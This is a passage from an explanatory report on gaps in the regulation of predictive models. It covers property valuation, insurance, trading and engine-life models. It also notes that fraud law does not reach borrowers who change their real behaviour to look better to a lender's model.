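The US valuation rule covers a mortgage lender's model but not the model a county uses to set property taxes, the estimates Zillow publishes, or a company that buys homes for itself, as Zillow did. The EU's list includes life and health insurance but not car insurance. None of the rules described here sets a standard for protecting the data behind a hedge fund's trading model, an airline's estimate of engine life, a refinery's soft sensor or a public weather forecast.

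Other laws still apply to some of these cases. Someone who tampers with a weather station can go to prison, as the Colorado farmers did. The SEC penalised Two Sigma under investment advisers' general duties to their clients. Aviation regulators set fixed life limits for critical engine parts. These laws punish fraud or limit the harm from a wrong prediction, but they don't specify how a model's owner should protect its training data.

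Fraud law also doesn't apply to people who change what they do rather than what they report. The participants in Kenya who made extra calls had accurate call records. A borrower who does the same to look richer hasn't necessarily broken any law, so the lender has to rely on inputs that are hard to change or on a model that accounts for changes in them.
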